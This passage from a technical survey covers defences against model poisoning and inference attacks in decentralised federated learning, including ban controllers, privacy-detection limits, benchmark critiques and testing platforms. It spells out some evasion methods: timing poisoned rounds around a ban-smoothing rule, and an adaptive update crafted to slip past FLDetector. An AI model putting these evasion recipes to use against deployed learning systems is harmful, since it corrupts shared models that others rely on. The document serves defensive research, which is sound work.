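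$$z_j = \frac{1}{|R_j|}\sum_{i \in R_j}\frac{q_{ij}-\bar q_j}{\sigma_j+\varepsilon}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is node $i$'s score for node $j$, $R_j$ is the set of nodes that scored it, $\bar q_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. As published, this measure is always zero, because differences from a mean sum to zero. The detector also receives the individual scores, so it can still use their variation.

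An anomaly detector called half-space trees turns these features and the member's history into an anomaly score. To avoid banning a node for one bad round, the controller averages the new anomaly score with the previous smoothed value, and bans the node if the result is above 0.55. For example, if the smoothed value is 0.2 and the next two anomaly scores are both 0.8, the smoothed value rises first to 0.5, which is below the threshold, and then to 0.65, which leads to a ban.

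An attacker could exploit the smoothing. An anomaly score below 0.275 resets the node's record to zero. If scores cannot exceed 1, one bad round after a reset can raise the smoothed value to at most 0.5. An attacker that poisoned every other round would never be banned if its score fell below 0.275 in the rounds between.

#### What the bans achieved

The team tested the system with IID MNIST data. The table shows the honest nodes' percentage accuracy after 20 rounds and the share of honest nodes that the controllers wrongly banned. In the "enlarged" attack, malicious nodes reversed their updates and made them much larger.

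| Organisations and attack | No bans | Controllers' bans | Perfect bans | Honest nodes banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, noise | 85.3 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 10.9 |
| 1, enlarged | 83.1 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 10.6 |
| 1, reversed | 97.7 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 11.8 |
| 2, reversed | 89.7 | 88.3 | 90.1 | 11.2 |
| 2, enlarged | 10.1 | 67.7 | 72.1 | 14.0 |
| 3, reversed, attackers linked to other organisations | 66.4 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 4.7 |
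| 3, enlarged, attackers linked to other organisations | 82.4 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 2.9 |
| 3, enlarged, attackers linked only within their own | 80.1 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 5.3 |

The bans made a large difference in only one of the eight tests, where the aggregation rule had failed completely. In the other seven, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points, and even perfect bans would have helped little because WFAgg was already withstanding the attack.

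The controllers' F1 scores for identifying attackers were between 22.5 and 58.1 per cent. In the test where bans helped most, the F1 score and the false ban rate together imply that only about a fifth of the nodes marked as malicious really were. The true share may be higher, because nodes stop sending alerts about an attacker once it is banned, so the attacker can be counted as missed in later rounds. The bans restored most of the lost accuracy despite many mistakes, but the same mistakes would probably do more harm with non-IID data.

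The detector depends on alerts that may be wrong. False bans increased when four of 20 nodes were malicious, and Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues suggest that attackers then made up about half of an average node's eight neighbours. Something else probably contributed to the false bans, because if attackers were placed at random, a node with eight neighbours would have only 1.7 malicious ones on average and would have all four less than 2 per cent of the time.

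The attackers in these tests changed their models but otherwise followed the protocol. A malicious node could also send low trust scores for honest neighbours. The controller would then pass the false accusation to every member, whereas in ordinary DFL it would affect only the node that made it. The system's overhead is small. In a network of 20 nodes, alerts and replies came to about 3 kilobytes per round, compared with 31.7 megabytes for the models.

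### How close existing systems come

No published DFL system appears to combine anomaly detection, a supervised classifier and moving target defence while protecting against both poisoning and inference attacks. The table compares the closest systems, including two described in earlier sections.

| System | Anomaly detection | Classifier | Moving target defence | Server for training | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
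| CyberForce | Device behaviour | Combined with the policy | Four device measures | Yes | Malware |
| Traffic-based system | No | Device traffic | Changes participants | Yes | Poisoning from hijacked devices |
| Multi-organisation design | Received models and pooled alerts | No | No, only bans | No, but a controller in each organisation | Poisoning |
| Feng and colleagues' 2024 framework | Received models | No | Changes neighbours and aggregation rules | No | Poisoning |
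| Martínez Beltrán and colleagues' module | No | No | Changes neighbours and addresses | No, but a security controller | Eavesdropping and eclipse attacks |

The University of Zurich group has worked on most of the necessary parts. Its CyberDFL project lists CyberForce, AugMixCloak and the topology inference attack as separate publications. Chao Feng, the first author of many of the group's papers, was due to defend a doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust and Sustainable Decentralized Federated Learning*, on 17 September 2026. The university's announcement, *Public PhD Thesis Defense of Chao Feng*, gives the title and committee but does not mention a combined system.

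Some of the existing parts interfere with one another, so combining them would take more than software engineering. For example, changing a node's neighbours can erase the history that a detector such as Sentinel uses to evaluate them. The multi-organisation design avoids this by keeping each node's record with its controller, so the record survives when neighbours change. Privacy and detection also conflict, and that conflict is harder to avoid.

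### Why privacy makes attackers harder to detect

Privacy defences hide how one node's model differs from the others, but detectors rely on those differences. With secure aggregation, a node sees only a sum. If three neighbours hold 0.2, 0.3 and 30 for some parameter, the node receives 30.5 and can tell that something is wrong, but not which neighbour caused it. It can reject the whole sum, but that also discards the two honest models. If the attacker sends 0.6 instead of 30, the total of 1.1 may not look suspicious.

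Replacing neighbours to defend against poisoning can increase a node's exposure to inference attacks, because each replacement receives its model. Suppose a node has ten honest neighbours and replaces any that its detector flags. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per neighbour per round, it replaces one neighbour every two rounds on average. After 20 rounds, about ten additional nodes have received its models, even though no one has attacked.

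#### A limit on detection

Palanciyan (2025), in *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, derives a limit on how well any detector can work when nodes add noise. Let $D$ record whether a node is honest or malicious, $X$ be its gradient and $Y$ be random noise. The detector sees only $Z = X + Y$. If $I$ stands for mutual information, measured in bits, then

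$$I(D;Z) \le I(X;Z) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the privacy budget, the most that the message may reveal about the gradient. (This is not the delta of differential privacy.) The left-hand inequality holds because a node's honesty affects the message only through its gradient. A message that reveals little about the gradient must therefore reveal little about honesty.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a minimum error rate. If honest and malicious nodes are equally common, the detector's error rate $P_e$ must satisfy

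$$-P_e\log_2 P_e - (1-P_e)\log_2(1-P_e) \ge 1-\delta$$

If the gradient and the noise are both normally distributed, the noise variance must be at least $1/(2^{2\delta}-1)$ times the gradient variance to stay within the budget. The table gives some examples.

| Privacy budget, in bits | Variance of noise relative to gradient | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11% |
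| 0.1 | 6.7 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 72 | 44% |

With a budget of 0.01 bits, even the best detector does little better than chance. This result assumes that malicious gradients pass through the same noise as honest ones and vary about as much. Attackers whose gradients vary more are easier to detect, so the trade-off protects subtle attackers most. By Palanciyan's formula, if malicious gradients have ten times the variance of honest ones, a message that reveals 0.1 bits about an honest node reveals 0.66 bits about the attacker, and the minimum error rate falls from 32 to 6 per cent.

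The limit also applies only to what the detector has seen. The detector could gather more evidence by combining messages from many rounds, but a curious neighbour could do the same to learn about the data.

#### What happened in simulations

Palanciyan tested the trade-off on MNIST with 20 nodes, two of them malicious. Each node isolated neighbours whose values were too far from the median. The nodes protected their messages with random noise, secret masks that cancel out in the sum, or subspace perturbation. Subspace perturbation is based on the masks that Yu and colleagues analysed in joint optimisation, which hide the gradient without changing the final result.

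False alarms increased with noise, even when nobody was attacking. Masking caused many false alarms in most tests, because each masked message looks random by itself. The table shows final accuracy on new images, in per cent, with the noise and the perturbation at their highest setting, a variance of 10,000.

| Attack | No privacy | Noise | Masks | Subspace perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 93.5 |
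| Random models | 53.1 | 92.2 | 57.1 | 47.0 |
| Added noise | 93.5 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| LIE | 94.8 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| Reversed models | 97.3 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 97.0 |
| Flipped labels | 93.2 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 93.1 |

The most likely explanation for the recurring figure of 92.2 per cent is that the nodes isolated all their neighbours and trained alone. Noise with a variance of 10,000 typically changes every parameter by about 100, so a node that averaged such messages would have a useless model. The nodes' accuracy on their own training images was also at or close to 100 per cent in most of these runs, which is consistent with training alone.

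Palanciyan counts stable accuracy as a strength of masking, but here it probably means that the nodes had stopped cooperating. That would also explain why noise seemed to protect them so well against random models, since the detector flagged every node and so removed the attackers too.

Subspace perturbation often gave the best balance at moderate settings, although it did not help against random models. Some of the differences in the table may come from unstable training, since reversed models are very unlikely to have raised accuracy from 94.3 to 97.3 per cent. The thesis concludes that none of the three methods combined strong privacy with reliable detection and high accuracy under every attack.

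### Designs that ease the conflict

The survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) notes that several mechanisms both reduce inference attacks and improve robustness. Clipping is a plausible example, because it limits how much any one contribution can change the model. For privacy, each node clips its own gradients, but a malicious node can skip this step. To limit poisoning, the receiver therefore has to do the clipping, as in ClippedGossip, and it must see the individual models to do so.

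Cryptography can enforce such a limit without revealing the model to the receiver. In EIFFeL, a design for server-based learning, participants prove that their hidden updates pass a public test, such as a maximum length, before the system adds them up. A length limit would block a hugely boosted update but not a reversed one, which is the same length as the original. Checking for reversal requires comparing the model with others, which is harder to do while keeping them hidden. The checks can also weaken privacy, and *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) examines vulnerabilities in schemes that try to both protect privacy and prevent poisoning.

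AdaptiveShield compromises by hiding individual models inside small groups. If a node has 12 neighbours in four groups of three, it can compare the four group sums and reject the one that differs most from the rest. Rejecting a group with one attacker also discards two honest models, and four sums hide less than a single total would. Larger groups give better privacy, but each rejection can discard more honest models.

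Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. A detector inside one could examine every neighbour's model and release only the filtered average. According to *Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, such hardware can protect models from inference with little extra computation, which suits small devices. But each DFL node would need a suitable processor, and its neighbours would have to trust the manufacturer. The released averages could still leak information, especially if a node has only one or two neighbours.

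Detectors can also use evidence that the privacy defence does not hide. Adding noise to a model does not conceal botnet traffic or malware on the device that sent the model, so the traffic classifier and CyberForce's autoencoder could work alongside differential privacy or secure aggregation. Each device could run its own detector and report to its neighbours only whether the detector had raised an alarm. This would keep the device's activity logs private, but a dishonest owner could falsely report that there was no alarm.

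## How the defences have been tested

A defence that works in one experiment may fail in another because the network, the data or the attacker is different. Most tests of DFL defences use at most a few dozen simulated nodes, standard datasets of small images, and attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

### What a sound test varies

Topology determines how many models a node can compare. Krum may work with nine neighbours, but its guarantee does not hold in a ring, where each node has two.

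The number of nodes matters even if the malicious share stays the same. In a ring of ten nodes with one attacker, no honest node can have two malicious neighbours. In a ring of 50 with five attackers, the attackers can surround four honest nodes by taking every second position. If they are placed at random, they surround 0.4 honest nodes on average. Position can also decide the result, as Gabrielli and Tolomei showed when they made BALANCE fail almost completely against a backdoor just by moving the attackers.

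Some tests of ClippedGossip added attackers to a complete honest network. Other studies raise the malicious share by turning honest nodes into attackers, which also removes honest training data. With nine attackers among ten nodes, the one honest node has a tenth of the data, so its accuracy would fall even with a perfect defence. A fair test therefore needs two baselines: the same honest nodes training together without attackers, and each honest node training alone.

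The data should be uneven in some runs, because even data make poisoned models easier to recognise.

Finally, a test should include attackers who know the defence. They can use an adaptive attack, which is tuned against that defence, whereas a fixed attack is the same whatever the defence. Suppose a node uses BALANCE, has a parameter vector of length 10, and accepts models up to a distance of 3 away. A fixed attack that adds heavy noise might send a model 50 away, which the node rejects every time. An adaptive attacker would send one 2.9 away, in the most harmful direction it can find. This is easier in DFL than in server-based learning, because the attacker receives its victim's individual model and can measure the distance. Raynal and colleagues' attacks on ClippedGossip were adaptive.

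### DART

In 2024, Feng and colleagues used DART to run the same poisoning attacks on server-based learning and DFL. They compared plain averaging with six defences on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ten nodes trained for ten rounds on evenly split data, and between one and nine of them were malicious. Three of the five fixed attacks aimed at general damage, through random labels, noisy training images or noise added to the model. The other two relabelled 7s as 4s or planted the backdoor with an X.

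With plain averaging, poisoning harmed a fully connected DFL network and server-based learning about equally, as expected, since both average the same models. Sparser networks did worse. When half of the nodes trained on random labels on MNIST, F1 was 83 per cent in the fully connected network, 47 per cent in the star and 42 per cent in the ring. In random networks, nodes with eight neighbours resisted general damage best and nodes with two resisted it worst, because having more neighbours gave a node more honest models to dilute the bad ones. This may not hold for every attack, since Syros and colleagues' boosted backdoors were most effective in the network with the most links.

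The table shows F1 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, when malicious nodes in a fully connected network added noise to their models.

| Rule | 10% malicious | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Krum | 66.0 | 67.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Median | 70.1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Sentinel | 67.1 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 67.4 |
| Voyager | 65.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

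Feng and colleagues conclude that Sentinel and Voyager, the two defences designed for DFL, can resist a large malicious majority. But when 90 per cent of the nodes were malicious, the one honest node using Sentinel scored as well as nine honest nodes did together, so cooperation seems to have added nothing. Cooperation could have helped, because plain averaging reached 73 per cent when one node used random labels.

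Voyager's result is also puzzling. Voyager adds neighbours, but a fully connected network has none to add, and Krum, Voyager's aggregation rule, failed when used alone once half of the nodes were malicious. The version in DART probably disconnected suspicious nodes instead of adding neighbours.

Against targeted attacks, Sentinel kept the success rate of relabelling below 2 per cent in every test and limited that of the backdoor to at most 13 per cent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, the backdoor succeeded 68 per cent of the time in a fully connected network with 90 per cent of nodes malicious, close to the 72 per cent under plain averaging.

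Some of DART's figures look like the result of failed runs or of where the malicious nodes happened to be placed. With Krum in a ring on MNIST, F1 was 1 per cent when 50 per cent of nodes used random labels, but 94 per cent when 70 per cent did. On CIFAR-10, with 70 per cent of nodes using random labels, Krum scored 61 per cent with a central server and 2 per cent in a fully connected DFL network, although it compares the same ten models in both. DART reports one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so readers cannot tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

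Feng and colleagues named optimised attacks and uneven data as open problems. Later studies addressed both, and found that DMPA and well-placed backdoors did damage that DART's fixed attacks could not reveal. Vaishnav and colleagues added moving nodes and the missing comparison with training alone. The honest nodes' final accuracy agreed to within 7 percentage points across the two software backends they used. However, they measured the effect of movement against a fixed, fully connected network, so the comparison also includes the effect of changing the number of neighbours.

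### Six faults in published tests

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found six recurring faults. They retested three defences with the faults corrected. All their experiments used a server, so their implications for DFL are partly inference.

| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Testing only on MNIST | about 30% |
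| Splitting the data evenly | about 50% |
| Using a training method that learns slowly | about 40% |
| Not testing very large networks in which few clients join each round | 76% |
| Using only simple attacks | about 40% |
| Not reporting results for individual clients | 96% |

MNIST is an easy dataset, so a good result on it may owe more to the dataset than to the defence. With a fifth of the clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1 point of accuracy on MNIST but as much as 50 points on CIFAR-10. DART's results also show this problem in DFL. When half of the nodes used random labels, plain averaging, which is not a defence, still scored 83 per cent on MNIST but 2 per cent on CIFAR-10.

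How evenly data is split among clients can change how well a defence performs in tests. Khan and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST using Dirichlet distributions. Making the split more uneven (an alpha of 0.1 instead of 0.5) lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 88 to 86 per cent without an attack, but from 80 to 59 per cent under one. A stronger attack lowered it to 51 per cent. The splitting method also mattered. Another popular method puts clients into groups whose members have nearly identical data, and even at its most uneven setting, accuracy under the first attack was 75 per cent. DFL tests should also report whether nodes with similar data are neighbours.

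The number of training rounds can affect how much damage an attack does in a test. On MNIST, an attack cut accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent when clients took one training step per round for 2,000 rounds. When clients trained for longer between exchanges, the model reached 98 per cent in 50 rounds and the attack cut this only to 96. Slow training gives the attacker more time. DFL tests often stop after ten rounds, so they could miss a backdoor like Syros and colleagues', which needed about 100 rounds to work almost every time on CIFAR-10.

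On a language task with over 300,000 clients, attackers who controlled less than 2 per cent of them did no harm, even with plain averaging. Khan and colleagues argue that larger shares are unrealistic, since controlling 20 per cent would mean hijacking about 60,000 devices. Their argument is less reassuring in decentralised federated learning, because a single attacker can supply a third of the average its neighbour computes, however large the network is.

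**Simple attacks.** The most striking correction involves FLDetector, in which a server predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too far. Against an older attack, it caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without a false alarm. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack that makes the same prediction $\hat g$ and sends

$$\hat g + r\,\frac{D}{\lVert D \rVert}$$

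where $D$ is a harmful direction and $r$ is the average distance between the predicted and actual updates. The malicious update is then no further from its prediction than a typical one. With 20 per cent of clients malicious and federated averaging, FLDetector missed every attacker on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10 it missed two thirds of them and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the honest clients.

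Results from server-based federated learning cannot show how well a given DFL defence would work against an attack of this kind. But most DFL defences have been tested only against fixed attacks, so their good results should be treated with the same caution as FLDetector's first results.

**Average accuracy can obscure the harm to individual nodes.** Under attack, the shared model was 66 per cent accurate overall on FEMNIST, but most individual clients got less than that. Averages over examples can mislead too. When Khan and colleagues gave one class of CIFAR-10 ten times as many training images as each of the others, overall accuracy under attack was 48 per cent, but the average of the per-class accuracies was 27 per cent. The spread matters even more in DFL because each node has its own model. Raynal and colleagues' sandtrap attack left one victim at 15 per cent accuracy and the other seven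 honest nodes at 62 per cent, which gives an average of 56 per cent across all eight.

The review also shows why a defence should be compared with a simple baseline. FedRecover repairs a poisoned model by estimating the updates that clients would have sent, and occasionally collects real updates to correct the estimates. In one test it reached about 76 per cent accuracy, while retraining from scratch with only the honest clients reached about 80 per cent for the same amount of communication.

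### Shared platforms

Tests are easier to compare when researchers run them on the same software. Many of the Zurich and Murcia groups' experiments used Fedstellar, which runs each node in a container, an isolated software environment on a shared computer. Its successor, Nebula, appeared in May 2024. Users choose the topology, dataset, data split, aggregation rule and attack, and mark which nodes are malicious. They can also set distances between nodes to simulate delays.

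Old experiments may not run again even if they were built on a shared platform. In *Feature Integration for an Open-source Decentralized Federated Learning Platform*, Näscher and Rozek (2025) had to rebuild features from four student projects, including Ye's switching of aggregation rules and Gao's privacy tests. The projects had used different versions of Fedstellar, and none of their code was compatible with the latest version or with Nebula. In a later thesis, *Design and Implementation of a Lightweight Decentralized Federated Learning Platform*, Näscher (2025) argues that existing platforms are hard to install, extend and debug. His alternative uses a central coordinator to start and synchronise experiments and collect results, while the nodes still train and average models among themselves.

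*Fenics* (Saha, Nova and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source platform for studying how an attacker's position in the network affects learning. The demonstration used ten simulated nodes, with Fashion-MNIST data split unevenly among them and plain averaging to combine their models. One malicious node added noise to its model in five of 15 rounds. When it was at the centre of the network, average accuracy dropped from 87 to 10 per cent in one round. When it was at the edge, with one neighbour, the network converged three rounds later than without an attack. The node attacked in different rounds in the two runs, so position may not explain the whole difference. The gap was much smaller in the overall comparison, where accuracy was 84 per cent with the attacker at the centre, 89 with it at the edge and 91 without an attack.

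Fenics can also simulate a delay attack, in which nodes hold back their models. Two such nodes hardly affected accuracy, but the average round took 1,303 seconds instead of 1,169. This effect is uncertain, because rounds took 1,289 seconds in the run with the poisoner at the edge, where no nodes held back their models.

### What physical devices add

DART's simulated network had no delays and lost no messages. Feng, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, ran Nebula on three Raspberry Pis and a Jetson Nano (a small computer with a graphics processor), all connected by cable. In a fully connected network, the devices reached the same F1 scores as a simulation using four containers on an ordinary computer (82 per cent on MNIST and 81 per cent on Fashion-MNIST), but they took much longer to train.

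Memory was a tighter limit on the devices. They used about a third of their memory, compared with 7 per cent for the containers, although a third of a 4-gigabyte board's memory and 7 per cent of a 16-gigabyte computer's are both a little over a gigabyte. One Raspberry Pi had only 2 gigabytes, which leaves little room for a defence that stores many earlier models. Each device drew between 3 and 3.5 watts and used up to 1,404 joules per run, which implies about seven minutes of training.

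The tests used evenly split data and included no attacks, defences or dropped connections.

Attackers can also break wireless links. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) describes a laboratory wireless network in which an attacker disconnected devices during server-based training. The attack worked because the network did not protect its control messages, and small devices do not consistently support such protection. In DFL, a dropped link also changes the average, an effect that simulations with perfect links leave out. If a node in a ring has one malicious neighbour and loses the honest one, the attacker's weight rises from a third to a half under equal weighting.

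### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Server-based federated learning is in commercial use, including in Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit risk prediction at WeBank (Khan and colleagues). The closest documented uses of DFL are in medical research, under the name swarm learning. Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues used it to detect breast cancer in MRI scans (*Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*, 2025), and Xie, Wang and colleagues used it to help diagnose fractures (*Swarm learning network for privacy-preserving and collaborative deep learning assisted diagnosis*, 2025).

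Swarm learning is not always DFL, if DFL means that every node does its own averaging. According to *Decentralized Personalization for Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Gossip Contrastive Mutual Learning* (2025), a randomly chosen participant averages the models for everyone in each round. *Simplified Swarm Learning Framework for Robust and Scalable Diagnostic Services* (2025) notes that Hewlett Packard Enterprise's product relies on a blockchain-based coordinator. The paper proposes a version without a coordinator, in which a device accepts an averaged model only if it passes an 80 per cent validation threshold. This check could stop general damage to the model but would miss most backdoors.

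A study can use data from several hospitals without running its network between them. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* reports that the 2021 study that introduced swarm learning simulated its network by dividing datasets among nodes. *SwarmMAP*, which labels cell types in genetic data, used three separate peers "representing the institutions".

Connecting real hospitals can be difficult. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a server-based project to outline organs for children's radiotherapy, in which firewalls prevented the two sites from communicating directly. One site had to upload its models to cloud storage, and a program at the other site collected them from there. A fully connected DFL network of ten hospitals would need 45 working links, and a relay like this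 one would give attackers another place to intercept or alter models.

All the experiments on attacking DFL were run in simulations or on laboratory devices, and none of the studies documents an attack on a DFL network in everyday use. The studies therefore cannot show how often such attacks happen or which kind a real network is most likely to face.
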